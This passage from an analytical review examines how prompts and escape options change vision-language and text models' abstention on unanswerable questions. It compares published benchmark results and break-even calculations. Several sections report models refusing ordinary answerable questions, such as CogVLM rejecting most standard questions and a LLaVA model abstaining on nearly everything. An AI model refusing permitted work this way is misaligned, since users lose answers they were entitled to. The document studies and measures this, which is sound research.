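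People also find such questions harder. In an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues (2014), which Tam and colleagues cite, students' average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the right answer. The language models' average loss was about twice as large, though the questions were different. The paper also compares this to eyewitnesses, who tend to pick someone from a line-up even when the culprit isn't in it. Exam results are complicated by the fact that a student who doesn't know the answer may rule out the listed options and earn the mark by choosing "None of the above". Most of the models chose it too rarely to benefit much from this.

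Tam and colleagues also tested whether such questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones well. They subtracted the share of correct answers in the bottom 27% of models from the share in the top 27%. In science and mathematics, this difference rose from 0.374 on the original questions to 0.469 when "None of the above" was the correct answer. They present this as consistent with earlier research on people, but the study they cite found nearly equal values, 0.584 for ordinary questions and 0.581 for those with the option.

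Tam and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing Miyai and colleagues' conjecture about LLaVA-NeXT. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B on questions without a "None of the above" option, and other versions on a mixture in which the option was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The first version chose "None of the above" on 28.5% of the questions where it was right. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture raised this to 49.5%, and training on pairs of correct and incorrect responses raised it to 57.7%. When the option was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.1% to about 55% with either method. The training data had a large influence on how often the model chose the option, as the conjecture requires, but some of the gain came from choosing it more often whether or not it was right.

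### Wording and position

The wording of the option matters too. Tam and colleagues tried four phrases on three models, again with text-only questions, and recorded how often each model chose the phrase when it was the right answer:

| Wording | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer not found" | 13.4% | 22.4% | 37.6% |
| "No valid options" | 21.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
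| "None options are correct" | 25.6% | 35.8% | 49.4% |
| "None of the above" | 32.3% | 31.7% | 47.6% |

They call the models moderately sensitive to the wording, which seems an understatement for Llama, whose rate more than doubled between the worst phrase and the best. "None of the above" had the highest average by a very small margin, perhaps partly because exams use it so often, but two of the three models did better with another phrase. "Answer not found" might also read as a report of a failed search. No comparable test of wording seems to be available for questions about images, so it is unclear how much of the difference between question types in MM-UPD comes from the unusual phrase that Miyai and colleagues used for incompatible images.

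Wang and colleagues tested how the position of "None of the above" affected one VLM, Qwen3-VL. With the other options in random order, the model chose it 18.2% of the time as option A, 27.6% as B, 29.6% as C and 24.0% as D. The rate was low in every position, but the 11-point range is larger than some of the differences between models. The order of the other options may also matter, since Qwen3-VL chose "None of the above" only 17.4% of the time in the main Video-MME test, where it was also the last option.

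The phrase "None of the above" may itself explain the low rate for A. It makes no literal sense as the first option, because nothing is above it, and as the second it rejects only the first. A developer who shuffles the options could avoid this with a phrase that doesn't depend on position, such as "None of the other options is correct" or Hasanov and colleagues' "Unanswerable".

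## Instructing the model to withhold an answer

A withholding instruction adds a sentence about when to reject the options, but leaves the options themselves unchanged. Miyai and colleagues put this sentence after the options. For absent answers and incompatible answer sets, they used "If all the options are incorrect, answer F. None of the above." For incompatible images, they used "If the given image is irrelevant to the question", followed by "answer F. The image and question are irrelevant."

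### The condition and the extra answer

Each of these sentences states a condition for the model to check and an answer to give if it holds. The answer closely resembles an escape option, with a letter and the same wording as the option in the other prompt, but it appears in the instruction instead of on the list. Its letter, F, also doesn't continue the list, since a four-option question ends at D and the version with the correct answer removed ends at C.

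One of the MM-UPD prompts lists the escape answer among the options and demands a bare letter. The other leaves the escape answer off the list, attaches a condition to it, and does not demand a bare letter. Any of these three changes could cause a difference in scores between the two prompts.

The instruction offers an extra answer and states when to use it. A developer could separate these two parts by giving the model only "You may also answer F. None of the above" or only "If all the options are incorrect, do not choose one." Miyai and colleagues tested neither version, so their results don't show which part is responsible for the instruction's effect.

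The two parts could affect the model's choice differently. In the earlier invented example, the options for a picture of rain did not include "rainy", and the model wrote the letter for "windy" because it scored 3.0 and a listed "None of the above" scored 2.5. Suppose that F also starts at 2.5 because the prompt mentions it, and that the condition adds 1 if the model finds every option wrong and subtracts 1 if it finds an acceptable one. A model that rejects "windy" then gives F a score of 3.5 and abstains. A model that accepts "windy" as close enough gives F only 1.5, so it is less likely to abstain than with a plain escape option.

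On a standard question, the same subtraction would make needless abstention less likely. But a real model may ignore the condition and respond only to the mention of F, and the instruction would then encourage abstention on every question. A model that starts its reply with a letter also has to check the condition before it writes anything. MM-UPD's instruction doesn't require the reply to start with a letter, so a model can discuss the options first.

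### The 2024 results with the instruction

Miyai and colleagues tested the instruction on the same seven models as the escape option. The table gives dual accuracy in per cent.

| Model | AAD, base | AAD, instruction | IASD, base | IASD, instruction | IVQD, base | IVQD, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.6 | 37.1 | 7.0 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| CogVLM-17B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
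| Qwen-VL-Chat | 17.8 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 25.7 | 44.6 | 32.2 | 53.6 | 18.8 | 60.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 18.3 | 38.8 | 31.4 | 57.8 | 29.8 | 54.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.2 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 61.9 | 53.4 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4V | 49.0 | 56.1 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 62.4 | 57.9 |

With the instruction, the score rose in 19 of the 21 comparisons and fell in two, both for GPT-4V. With the escape option, it rose in 14. CogVLM gained very little from the instruction because it also rejected most of the standard questions in the first two sets.

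As with the escape option, Gemini Pro's gain on incompatible images depends on how the researchers marked its answers to the base prompt. The gain is 41.3 points with the 2024 marking, and would be 22.5 points with the 2025 marking if the score with the instruction stayed the same.

All seven models scored lower on absent answers than on incompatible answer sets, even though the instruction was the same. This fits the idea that the condition is harder to check when the options are plausible.

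Gemini Pro and both LLaVA-NeXT models did better with the instruction than with the escape option on all three kinds of question, while CogVLM always did better with the option. GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat did better with the instruction on absent answers but not on the other two kinds. Miyai and colleagues describe the option as more effective for LLaVA-1.5. It was more effective on absent answers and incompatible images, but on incompatible answer sets LLaVA-1.5 scored 52.1% with the instruction and 46.1% with the option.

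No prompt was best for every model. The instruction gave the highest of the three scores in 12 of the 21 cases, and the option did so in eight. The base prompt was best only for GPT-4V on incompatible images. The better remedy could depend on the kind of flaw, even for a single model.

The largest difference was for LLaVA-NeXT-34B on incompatible answer sets, where it scored 61.9% with the instruction and 22.6% with the option. Both prompts offered the phrase "None of the above", so a tendency to avoid that phrase can't easily explain the low score with the option, unless the model abstained in other words under the instruction, which the judge also accepted. The instruction's explicit condition may have helped, or abstaining may have been easier when the prompt didn't require a letter.

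Dual accuracy also correlated more strongly with ordinary accuracy when models were given the instruction (about 0.75) than when they were given the option (about 0.2), for both absent answers and incompatible answer sets. Perhaps models that are better at ordinary questions are also better at following a conditional instruction, while the use of a listed option depends more on quirks of training. But with only seven models, one or two unusual results can change a correlation a lot, and CogVLM's results were very unusual.

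### A general instruction without a letter

Hasanov and colleagues used a broader instruction and put it in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's message. They told the model to respond with exactly "unanswerable" if it couldn't answer the question from the image. The possible reasons they listed were that a key object is missing, the question makes no sense, or the answer requires knowledge that the image doesn't contain. They also told the model not to guess.

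This instruction gives the model a word to use as an escape answer, without naming a letter or mentioning the options. Taken literally, it fits incompatible images much better than absent answers or incompatible answer sets. It doesn't cover absent answers, because if the picture shows rain and "rainy" is missing from the list, the model can still answer the question from the image. It doesn't clearly cover incompatible answer sets either, since the picture and question still belong together.

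The table shows how often two models correctly abstained with and without this instruction. Qwen3.5-2B is a small VLM released in 2026.

| Unanswerable questions | LLaVA-1.6, without | LLaVA-1.6, with | Qwen3.5-2B, without | Qwen3.5-2B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | 32.3% | 56.1% | 46.9% | 49.9% |
| Incompatible answer set | 65.3% | 87.2% | 65.1% | 82.6% |
| Incompatible image | 78.1% | 97.1% | 44.2% | 63.0% |
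| UNK-VQA | 33.2% | 93.8% | 12.6% | 16.4% |

LLaVA-1.6 abstained much more often on all four sets, including the absent-answer questions that the instruction doesn't literally cover. The instruction seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general. Hasanov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call this kind of prompting a "coarse global control".

Qwen3.5-2B changed much less on absent answers and UNK-VQA. It also lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on the answerable questions in each set. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction tuned on one model will affect another as strongly.

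Conflicting instructions may explain part of the difference on UNK-VQA. The user's message required a reply of only a letter, while the system prompt required the word "unanswerable". A model can't obey both exactly, although one of the lettered options was "Unanswerable". Hasanov and colleagues accepted either the word or that option's letter as an abstention.

The wording of an escape option can also suggest a condition for abstaining. On UNK-VQA, Hasanov and colleagues replaced the label "Unanswerable" with "The image does not provide enough information", with no withholding instruction in the prompt. LLaVA-1.6's correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 46.1%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 32.9%. Another label, "No listed answer is supported by the image", left both figures almost unchanged. Both labels give the model a reason to abstain, much as an instruction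 does, so stating a reason isn't enough to explain the effect.

### Specific and general wording

No controlled comparison of VLMs seems to be available to show whether a precise instruction works better than a broad one. A fair test would give the same VLM the same questions, keep the escape answer and its position fixed, and vary only the instruction. One instruction might refer to incorrect options, another to an unsuitable image, and a third only to insufficient evidence.

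The closest comparison of specific and general instructions comes from two separate experiments on models of the same family. MM-UPD's specific instructions raised LLaVA-NeXT-13B's dual accuracy by 20.5 points on absent answers, 26.4 on incompatible answer sets and 24.4 on incompatible images. The general instruction raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6's dual accuracy by 13.1 points on absent answers and 13.3 on incompatible answer sets, but lowered it by 1.1 on incompatible images.

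These figures only weakly favour the specific wording. The models differ in size, and the smaller one had less room to improve because it already scored 53.4% on incompatible images without the instruction. The researchers also placed the instructions differently and used different marking rules. Hasanov and colleagues' last two dual accuracies with the instruction are also too low to be consistent with the standard and unanswerable accuracies reported with them.

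Miyai and colleagues matched the specific wording to the flaw in each set, which gave it the same advantage as the escape option. The MM-UPD results don't cover an instruction that combines both conditions.

### A detailed prompt for text-only models

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested a much longer system prompt on text-only language models. Their benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, leave out necessary details, or concern events after the model's training.

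The prompt is adapted from earlier work by Brahman and colleagues. It instructs the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when there isn't enough evidence for an answer, and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, unclear or based on a wrong assumption. The prompt also covers personal opinions and the date of the model's knowledge. On a multiple-choice question, the model should pick an option only when the question is clear and the information is sufficient.

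With this prompt, both ordinary models and models trained to reason at length abstained on more of the unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues show the increases in charts but don't state the numbers. They also report that precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly.

Precision can stay nearly stable even when the prompt makes a model abstain on more answerable questions. Suppose a model faces 1,000 unanswerable and 1,000 answerable questions. Without the prompt, it abstains on 600 unanswerable and 30 answerable questions, so its precision is 95.2%. With the prompt, it abstains on 800 unanswerable and 60 answerable questions, and its precision is 93.0%. Precision falls by only about two points, although needless abstentions double. To learn how the prompt affects correct answers, researchers would have to compare accuracy on the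 answerable questions with and without the prompt.

The test may also have favoured the prompt, whose rules closely match the kinds of question in the benchmark, much as MM-UPD's instructions match its sets. The language model that marked the replies also used a broad definition of abstention, under which an approximate answer could count if it included a warning about the date of the answering model's knowledge. The prompt encouraged such warnings, so part of the increase may come from models adding them to answers they would have given anyway.

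In a similar test, Hasanov and colleagues adapted their own general instruction to text and gave it to Qwen3.5-2B with four AbstentionBench datasets. On the three sets of mathematical questions, correct abstentions rose on average from 71.0% to 82.4%, while correct answers fell from 71.3% to 67.5%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, correct abstentions rose from 83.3% to 90.9% and correct answers fell from 48.3% to 36.0%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the instruction would therefore have increased total correct responses in mathematics and reduced them on MuSiQue.

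Kirichenko and colleagues regard their prompt as useful in practice but unlikely to correct what they see as models' basic inability to reason about uncertainty. Their experiment doesn't directly test whether the prompt corrects this. A prompt can increase abstention by making the model more cautious in general, or by allowing it to report a problem it had already detected.

### Newer vision-language models

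Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, argue that many VLMs do detect the problem. They built 1,404 test pairs. Some consist of two videos made with a physics simulator, where the outcome is visible in one but in the other is hidden by a wall or cut off before a chaotic motion has settled. Other pairs keep the same video but replace the question with one that has no answer, such as one about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

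The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The standard prompt didn't mention abstention, while the guided prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. A third prompt asked for a reason and a final answer in JSON, a structured text format. Three language models graded the replies by majority vote. The table covers eight of the 16 VLMs and shows how often each correctly abstained.

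| Model | Standard prompt | JSON prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 28% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 54% | 78% |
| GPT-5 High | 10% | 10% | 57% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 3% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 44% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 28% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 46% | 76% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35% | 15% | 46% |

The guided prompt, which told models they could decline to answer, increased correct abstentions for all 16 models, by 11 to 56 percentage points. Accuracy on the answerable videos never changed by more than two points. The JSON prompt, which asked models to give their reason, changed abstention by seven points or less, except for LLaVA-Video-7B, which abstained much less often.

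These models are much newer than the seven in the 2024 experiment, yet many still rarely abstained unless prompted to. But TRAPSBench doesn't show how well the same instruction would work with multiple-choice questions. "I don't know" is a natural reply to an open question, but when given a list of options, the model can easily pick a letter instead. The guided prompt also describes missing evidence, which is the problem in most of the altered videos, so it might help less when the evidence is clear and only the right option is missing.

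Pramono and colleagues also examined how the instruction works inside three smaller models. They measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on unanswerable questions and on answerable ones. They then added this difference at one layer while the model responded to answerable questions from another set. In Qwen3-VL 8B, this raised abstention from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt and from 11% to 54% under the guided prompt.

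They conclude that the standard prompt blocks abstention and the guided prompt lets an existing signal through. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the instruction and the added activity both push the model towards abstention and there is no separate barrier for the instruction to remove. The rise from 11% to 54% multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 9.5. If the starting rate under the standard prompt was 0.1%, which rounds to zero, the same multiplication would raise it only to about 1%.

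The other two models behaved differently. In LLaVA-Video-7B, the added activity raised abstention on answerable questions from 13% to 50% under the standard prompt and from 16% to 50% under the guided one. Gemma 4 E4B was in between, rising from 3% to 17% under the standard prompt and from 25% to 39% under the guided one. Pramono and colleagues therefore limit their claim about a barrier to particular model families. They couldn't test it on the Gemini and GPT-5 models, which include the ones that gained most from the instruction, because outside researchers can't access those models' internal activity.

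## How much accuracy is lost on answerable questions

Miyai and colleagues (2024) found that their withholding instruction made models abstain on more unanswerable questions but lowered most models' accuracy on standard, answerable questions. CogVLM was the extreme case, rejecting most standard questions in the AAD and IASD sets.

### Standard accuracy in the 2024 experiment

Miyai and colleagues list standard accuracy for each ability, such as recognising an action or locating an object. The overall figures below are averages of those results, weighted by the number of questions for each ability. The same calculation gives CogVLM a dual accuracy of 3.8% on absent answers with the instruction, which matches the published score. The AAD columns cover the standard versions of the absent-answer questions, and the IVQD columns cover the standard versions of the incompatible-image questions.

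| Model | AAD, base | AAD, option | AAD, instruction | IVQD, base | IVQD, option | IVQD, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.4% | 70.4% | 68.7% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 67.7% |
| CogVLM-17B | 69.9% | 70.1% | 5.4% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.0% | 65.2% | 54.6% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 42.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 69.3% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 64.6% | 67.4% | 61.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 72.6% | 75.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 68.5% |
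| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 74.1% | 84.1% | 67.7% | 74.2% | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4V | 74.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.3% | 62.4% | 57.9% |

In the AAD columns, all seven models did worse with the instruction than with the base prompt. Six lost between 3 and 10 points, and CogVLM lost 64.5. The instruction adds no option to the list, so an extra rotation under circular evaluation can't explain these losses. Losses were similar on the standard versions of the IASD questions, which had the same instruction. Calculated the same way, they were 3.5 points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.7 for LLaVA-NeXT-34B, 8.5 for GPT-4V and 61.5 for CogVLM.

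Most models lost less accuracy with the instruction for incompatible images than in the AAD columns. LLaVA-1.5, CogVLM and LLaVA-NeXT-13B hardly changed, and LLaVA-NeXT-34B improved by nearly five points. Only Qwen-VL-Chat and, by a small margin, Gemini Pro lost more. CogVLM's results suggest that the condition in the instruction can matter a lot. It kept almost all its standard accuracy when the instruction referred to an irrelevant image, but lost almost all of it when the instruction referred to incorrect options. However, the irrelevant-image instruction also had little effect on CogVLM's abstention. The model correctly abstained on only 9.6% of the mismatched images, compared with 92.3% of the absent-answer questions.

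With the escape option, all seven models lost accuracy on the AAD standard questions compared with a letter-only prompt: 0.2 points for LLaVA-NeXT-34B, between 1 and 4 points for the next five models, and 6.6 points for GPT-4V. In the IVQD set, GPT-4V lost 12.9 points, while the other six changed by between −1.7 and +2.5. The letter-only prompt is a fairer baseline than the one in the table because the option prompt also tells the model to answer with a letter, which improves results on standard questions. The table therefore makes the loss look close to zero, and its AAD columns even show a ten-point gain for LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

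Some of this loss may come from the extra rotation that a fifth option can add. But Tam and colleagues found that text-only models lost an average of 6.4 points when "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong options, which kept the number of options the same. An escape option therefore probably lowers accuracy by itself, though usually by less than the instruction did in the 2024 results.

### Losses on particular kinds of question

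Accuracy on some types of question changed much more than the averages, in both directions. With the instruction, LLaVA-1.5 answered 31 fewer of the 820 AAD standard questions correctly. Of those 31, 16 were about recognising actions, where its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 63.3%. LLaVA-NeXT-34B's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 53.1% on recognising actions and from 86.2% to 64.9% on recognising celebrities, but rose from 59.4% to 90.6% on questions about social relationships.

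GPT-4V's overall loss of standard accuracy in the IVQD set is only about 6 points, partly because of an unusual gain on celebrity questions, where its accuracy rose from 45.6% with the base prompt to 79.4% with the instruction. Perhaps it had been declining to name real people, and the new prompt made it more likely to choose from the list. Without the celebrity questions, its standard accuracy fell 16 points, from 68.8% to 52.8%. On questions about where objects are, it fell from 50.0% to 19.4%.

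Some of these groups are small. The IVQD set, for example, has only 36 questions about the location of objects, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. Still, a developer whose users mostly ask one kind of question shouldn't assume that an overall loss of five points applies to that kind.

### An instruction added to an escape option

Hasanov and colleagues instead measured the loss by adding the general instruction described earlier to prompts that already offered an abstention option. The change in their results is therefore the additional effect of the instruction, which is close to what a developer would see after using both remedies together.

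The instruction opens by giving the model the task of answering questions about images. The rest is entirely about refusing, and none of it tells the model to still choose an option if one is right.

The table shows the percentage of answerable questions that each model got right with and without this instruction.

| Answerable questions from | LLaVA-1.6, without | LLaVA-1.6, with | Qwen3.5-2B, without | Qwen3.5-2B, with |
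|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-answer set | 81.1% | 75.7% | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| Incompatible-answer set | 78.8% | 73.8% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Incompatible-image set | 76.3% | 63.0% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| UNK-VQA | 37.5% | 6.1% | 43.4% | 43.0% |

LLaVA-1.6's losses on the first two sets are similar to most of those from 2024. On the incompatible-image set, it lost 13.3 points. That loss slightly reduced its dual accuracy, from 53.4% to 52.3%, even though the model now abstained on 97.1% of the mismatched images.

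Converted from points to questions, LLaVA-1.6's three losses are about 44, 46 and 47, so the losses in points may differ mainly because the IVQD set is much smaller. This would happen if the instruction mostly affected questions that all three sets share. Those might be celebrity questions, because the instruction tells the model to refuse if an answer "requires knowledge not present in the image", and a name usually does. This is a guess, because Hasanov and colleagues don't break the losses down by ability.

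On UNK-VQA, the instruction reduced LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on answerable questions to 6.1%. Each question had three ordinary options and an "Unanswerable" option, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy so far below that suggests that the model had mostly stopped choosing ordinary options. The 95% confidence interval for the harmonic mean was 34.6–35.8 without the instruction and 10.3–11.9 with it, so sampling error can't explain the drop.

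A large gain in abstention doesn't always require a large loss of correct answers. Qwen3.5-2B's largest loss was 0.8 points, or about three questions, on the incompatible-image set. Its abstention gains were smaller than LLaVA-1.6's on all four sets, but they still reached 17.5 points on incompatible answer sets and 18.8 points on incompatible images. Its dual accuracy on those two sets rose from 41.4% to 55.6% and from 31.2% to 44.4%.

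### The break-even share of unanswerable questions

The earlier formula for total accuracy gives a break-even share for any remedy. If the remedy lowers standard accuracy by L points and raises unanswerable accuracy by G points, and a share p of all questions is unanswerable, total accuracy changes by

pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive when

p > L / (L + G)

For LLaVA-1.6 on the absent-answer set, L is 5.4 and G is 23.8, so the break-even share is 5.4/29.2, or 18.5%. If fewer than 18.5% of the questions are unanswerable, adding the instruction reduces the total number of questions the model handles correctly. The break-even share is 18.6% for incompatible answer sets, 41.2% for incompatible images and 34.1% for UNK-VQA.

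Qwen3.5-2B's break-even shares are much lower, at 11.8% for absent answers, 1.1% for incompatible answer sets, 4.1% for incompatible images and 9.5% for UNK-VQA. But these shares depend on very small losses. On absent answers, the model lost about three right answers and gained about 25 correct abstentions. If it had lost eight right answers, the break-even share would have been 24%.

The same calculation for MM-UPD's instruction on absent answers gives results that vary widely among the 2024 models. All the figures are again calculated from Miyai and colleagues' results by ability.

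| Model | Loss on standard questions | Gain on absent-answer questions | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3.8 points | 43.9 points | 7.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 points | 28.8 points | 9.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 5.4 points | 24.5 points | 18.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 6.5 points | 16.3 points | 28.3% |
| GPT-4V | 9.5 points | 22.8 points | 29.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10.4 points | 19.1 points | 35.1% |
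| CogVLM-17B | 64.5 points | 91.8 points | 41.3% |

LLaVA-NeXT-34B and GPT-4V, the two models that already abstained best, have fairly high break-even shares. They had less to gain because they already abstained on about 60% of the absent-answer questions. For a model like this, a larger share of questions must be unanswerable to justify the same loss of correct answers.

CogVLM's break-even share of 41.3% overstates the value of the instruction, because a program that ignored the image and always replied "None of the above" could do better. That program would answer only the unanswerable questions correctly. CogVLM with the instruction beats CogVLM without it only when more than 41.3% of the questions are unanswerable, but it beats the program only when fewer than 41.1% are. The instruction is therefore not the best of the three choices for any mix of questions.

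By the same test, the instruction is better than both alternatives for LLaVA-1.6 on UNK-VQA only when between 34.1% and 49.6% of the questions are unanswerable. The range is much wider on absent answers, from 18.5% to 63.3%.

In benchmarks that pair each standard question with an unanswerable one, half the questions are unanswerable (p = 50%), which is above every break-even share given so far. At that share, the instruction would raise LLaVA-1.6's total accuracy on the absent-answer set by 9.2 points. If 5% of the questions were unanswerable, the instruction would lower total accuracy by 3.9 points.

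None of these experiments measured how common unanswerable questions are in ordinary use. A developer could estimate this by reading a sample of real questions. If 10 out of 200 are unanswerable, the true share is probably between about 3% and 9%. If all errors were equally serious, that estimate would be enough to reject an instruction with a break-even share of 18%.

### When a wrong answer costs more than an abstention

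The break-even formula treats every error as equally harmful, which is often wrong. If a person can check the picture whenever the model abstains, a needless abstention wastes a little time, while a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

Suppose that a needless abstention costs 1 and that choosing an option on an unanswerable question costs c. Suppose also that all the right answers the model lost became abstentions. The instruction then does more good than harm when

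p > L / (L + cG)

The table applies this to LLaVA-1.6.

| Unanswerable questions | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | 31.2% | 18.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Incompatible answer set | 31.3% | 18.6% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Incompatible image | 58.3% | 41.2% | 18.9% | 6.5% |
| UNK-VQA | 50.9% | 34.1% | 14.7% | 4.9% |

If a wrong answer is three times as bad as an abstention, the withholding instruction is worthwhile when about one question in 14 is unanswerable because its answer is absent. The instruction is harder to justify if an abstention is the more serious error, as it might be in a system that has to sort every object without help.

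The instruction may also replace wrong answers to standard questions with abstentions, a benefit the formula leaves out. Each replacement reduces the loss by c − 1, so if this happens on W per cent of the standard questions, the net loss on standard questions falls from L to L − (c − 1)W. When c is 2 and W equals L, the net loss is zero, and the instruction does no harm even if every question is answerable.

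This could matter a great deal for LLaVA-1.6, which failed on 62.5% of the answerable questions in UNK-VQA without the instruction. Many of those failures may have been wrong choices that became abstentions with it. But Hasanov and colleagues don't report wrong choices and needless abstentions separately, so W is unknown.

### Abstaining on nearly everything

*VisionTrap* does report needless abstentions, and its results show that a high abstention rate can be misleading. The dataset has 1,500 questions about 300 images of surreal scenes, animals fused with objects, and fictional or mythological figures. For example, one image shows a robotic horse, and the question is what the horse consumes to keep its machinery running. *VisionTrap* compares abstention on these questions with abstention on 1,000 answerable questions from VQA v2.0.

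With a prompt that listed no answer options, a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters abstained on 96.7% of the unanswerable questions and 97.2% of the answerable ones, so it could have answered at most 2.8% of the answerable ones correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 60% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the answerable ones.

If one question in ten is unanswerable, about 90% of the LLaVA model's abstentions would be needless, the same proportion as if it had abstained at random. For Gemini, about 69% would be needless. In 1,000 questions, it would abstain correctly on 60 and needlessly on 135, even though it is four times as likely to abstain on an unanswerable question as on an answerable one.

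The prompt's wording may explain much of the LLaVA result. Models had to return the number 5 if their answer matched a list of uncertain replies such as "It is impossible to answer." They also had to write just the option number, but this version of the prompt had no numbered options, so the only number it gave as a possible reply was 5, the code for abstention. *VisionTrap* suggests that LLaVA misunderstood the task. But a model that followed the requested format literally would have produced the same result, though Gemini evidently didn't follow it that way.

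The comparison also includes no prompt without an abstention instruction, so we can't calculate how many right answers the instruction prevented. The answerable questions aren't closely matched to the unanswerable ones either. They use ordinary photographs, while many of the unanswerable questions use obviously artificial pictures. A model could abstain more often on the unanswerable questions because the images look strange, without judging whether the question has an answer. Gemini's 45-point difference might therefore be smaller on a paired test such as MM-UPD.

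### Smaller losses on mathematics problems

Results from text-only models are sometimes more encouraging. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on problems that make no sense as stated. For example, a shopkeeper might give away more apples than she owns. Models often tried to solve them as if nothing was wrong, and even GPT-4o struggled. Prompting and fine-tuning both improved detection, with what Ma and colleagues call "minor and acceptable trade-offs".

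That judgement covers prompting and fine-tuning together, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost through prompting alone. Hasanov and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-2B on text questions are more specific. The table splits the earlier mathematics average into its three sets and adds the break-even shares, with MuSiQue for comparison.

| Questions | Right answers, without | Right answers, with | Correct abstentions, without | Correct abstentions, with | Break-even share |
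|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Math | 57.3% | 54.5% | 68.9% | 81.6% | 18.1% |
| UMWP | 80.9% | 75.8% | 54.2% | 68.0% | 27.0% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 97.6% | 31.9% |
| MuSiQue | 48.3% | 36.0% | 83.3% | 90.9% | 61.8% |

In mathematics, the instruction lowered accuracy on answerable problems by about three to five points. That loss could reasonably count as minor, but the gains on unanswerable problems were also modest, so the instruction increases total accuracy only when more than roughly a fifth to a third of the problems are unanswerable. On GSM8K, for example, the model already abstained on 89.9% of the unanswerable problems and had little room to improve. Whether a small loss is acceptable therefore depends on the size of the gain and how common unanswerable problems are.

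Allowing a model to abstain could reduce accuracy on answerable questions less in mathematics than in questions about images. A mathematics problem contains all the information in its text, and a model can often find a contradiction by working through it. With an image, the model also has to judge whether it has perceived the image well enough to answer. A cautious instruction might then make it reject answers based on details it perceived correctly but not very clearly.

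But the instruction doesn't always lower accuracy more on image questions than on text questions. Qwen3.5-2B lost less than one point on each set of image questions and more than that on every set of text questions. The answer format may partly explain this. The image prompts asked for a letter, and the researchers allowed at most 64 tokens. In the text tests, the model could write up to 1,024 tokens, which left more room for reasoning that ended in withholding an answer. Pramono and colleagues' results suggest that free-form answers don't always lead to this loss of accuracy, since their guided prompt never changed accuracy on answerable videos by more than two points.

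The model seems to matter at least as much. With the same instruction and the same image questions, LLaVA-1.6 lost 31.4 points on UNK-VQA and Qwen3.5-2B lost 0.4. Ma and colleagues also found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more sensitive to unreasonable problems, but often produced very long replies that never reached a conclusion. A user would have to wait for such a reply and still get neither an answer nor a clear abstention, a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure.

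## Better judgement or only more caution

An instruction can increase abstention on unanswerable questions either by improving the model's judgement, so that it separates answerable from unanswerable questions more accurately, or by making it more cautious, so that it abstains more often on both. Accuracy on unanswerable questions rises either way, so that figure alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

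### Abstention as a threshold on a noisy score

Suppose a model scores each question by how unanswerable it seems and abstains when the score is above a threshold. The score is noisy. A blurred photograph can give an answerable question a high score, and a plausible wrong option can give an unanswerable question a low one. In this invented example, the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and answerable questions average 0.

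| | Starting point | More caution | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of unanswerable questions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct abstention | 30.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Over-abstention | 6.7% | 30.9% | 6.7% |

Lowering the threshold raises both correct abstention and over-abstention, but the scores of answerable and unanswerable questions overlap as much as before. A randomly chosen unanswerable question still scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one 76% of the time. This percentage is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. Better judgement reduces the overlap. In the last column, the AUROC is 92%, and the model gains as many correct abstentions as it does from lowering the threshold, with no extra over-abstention.

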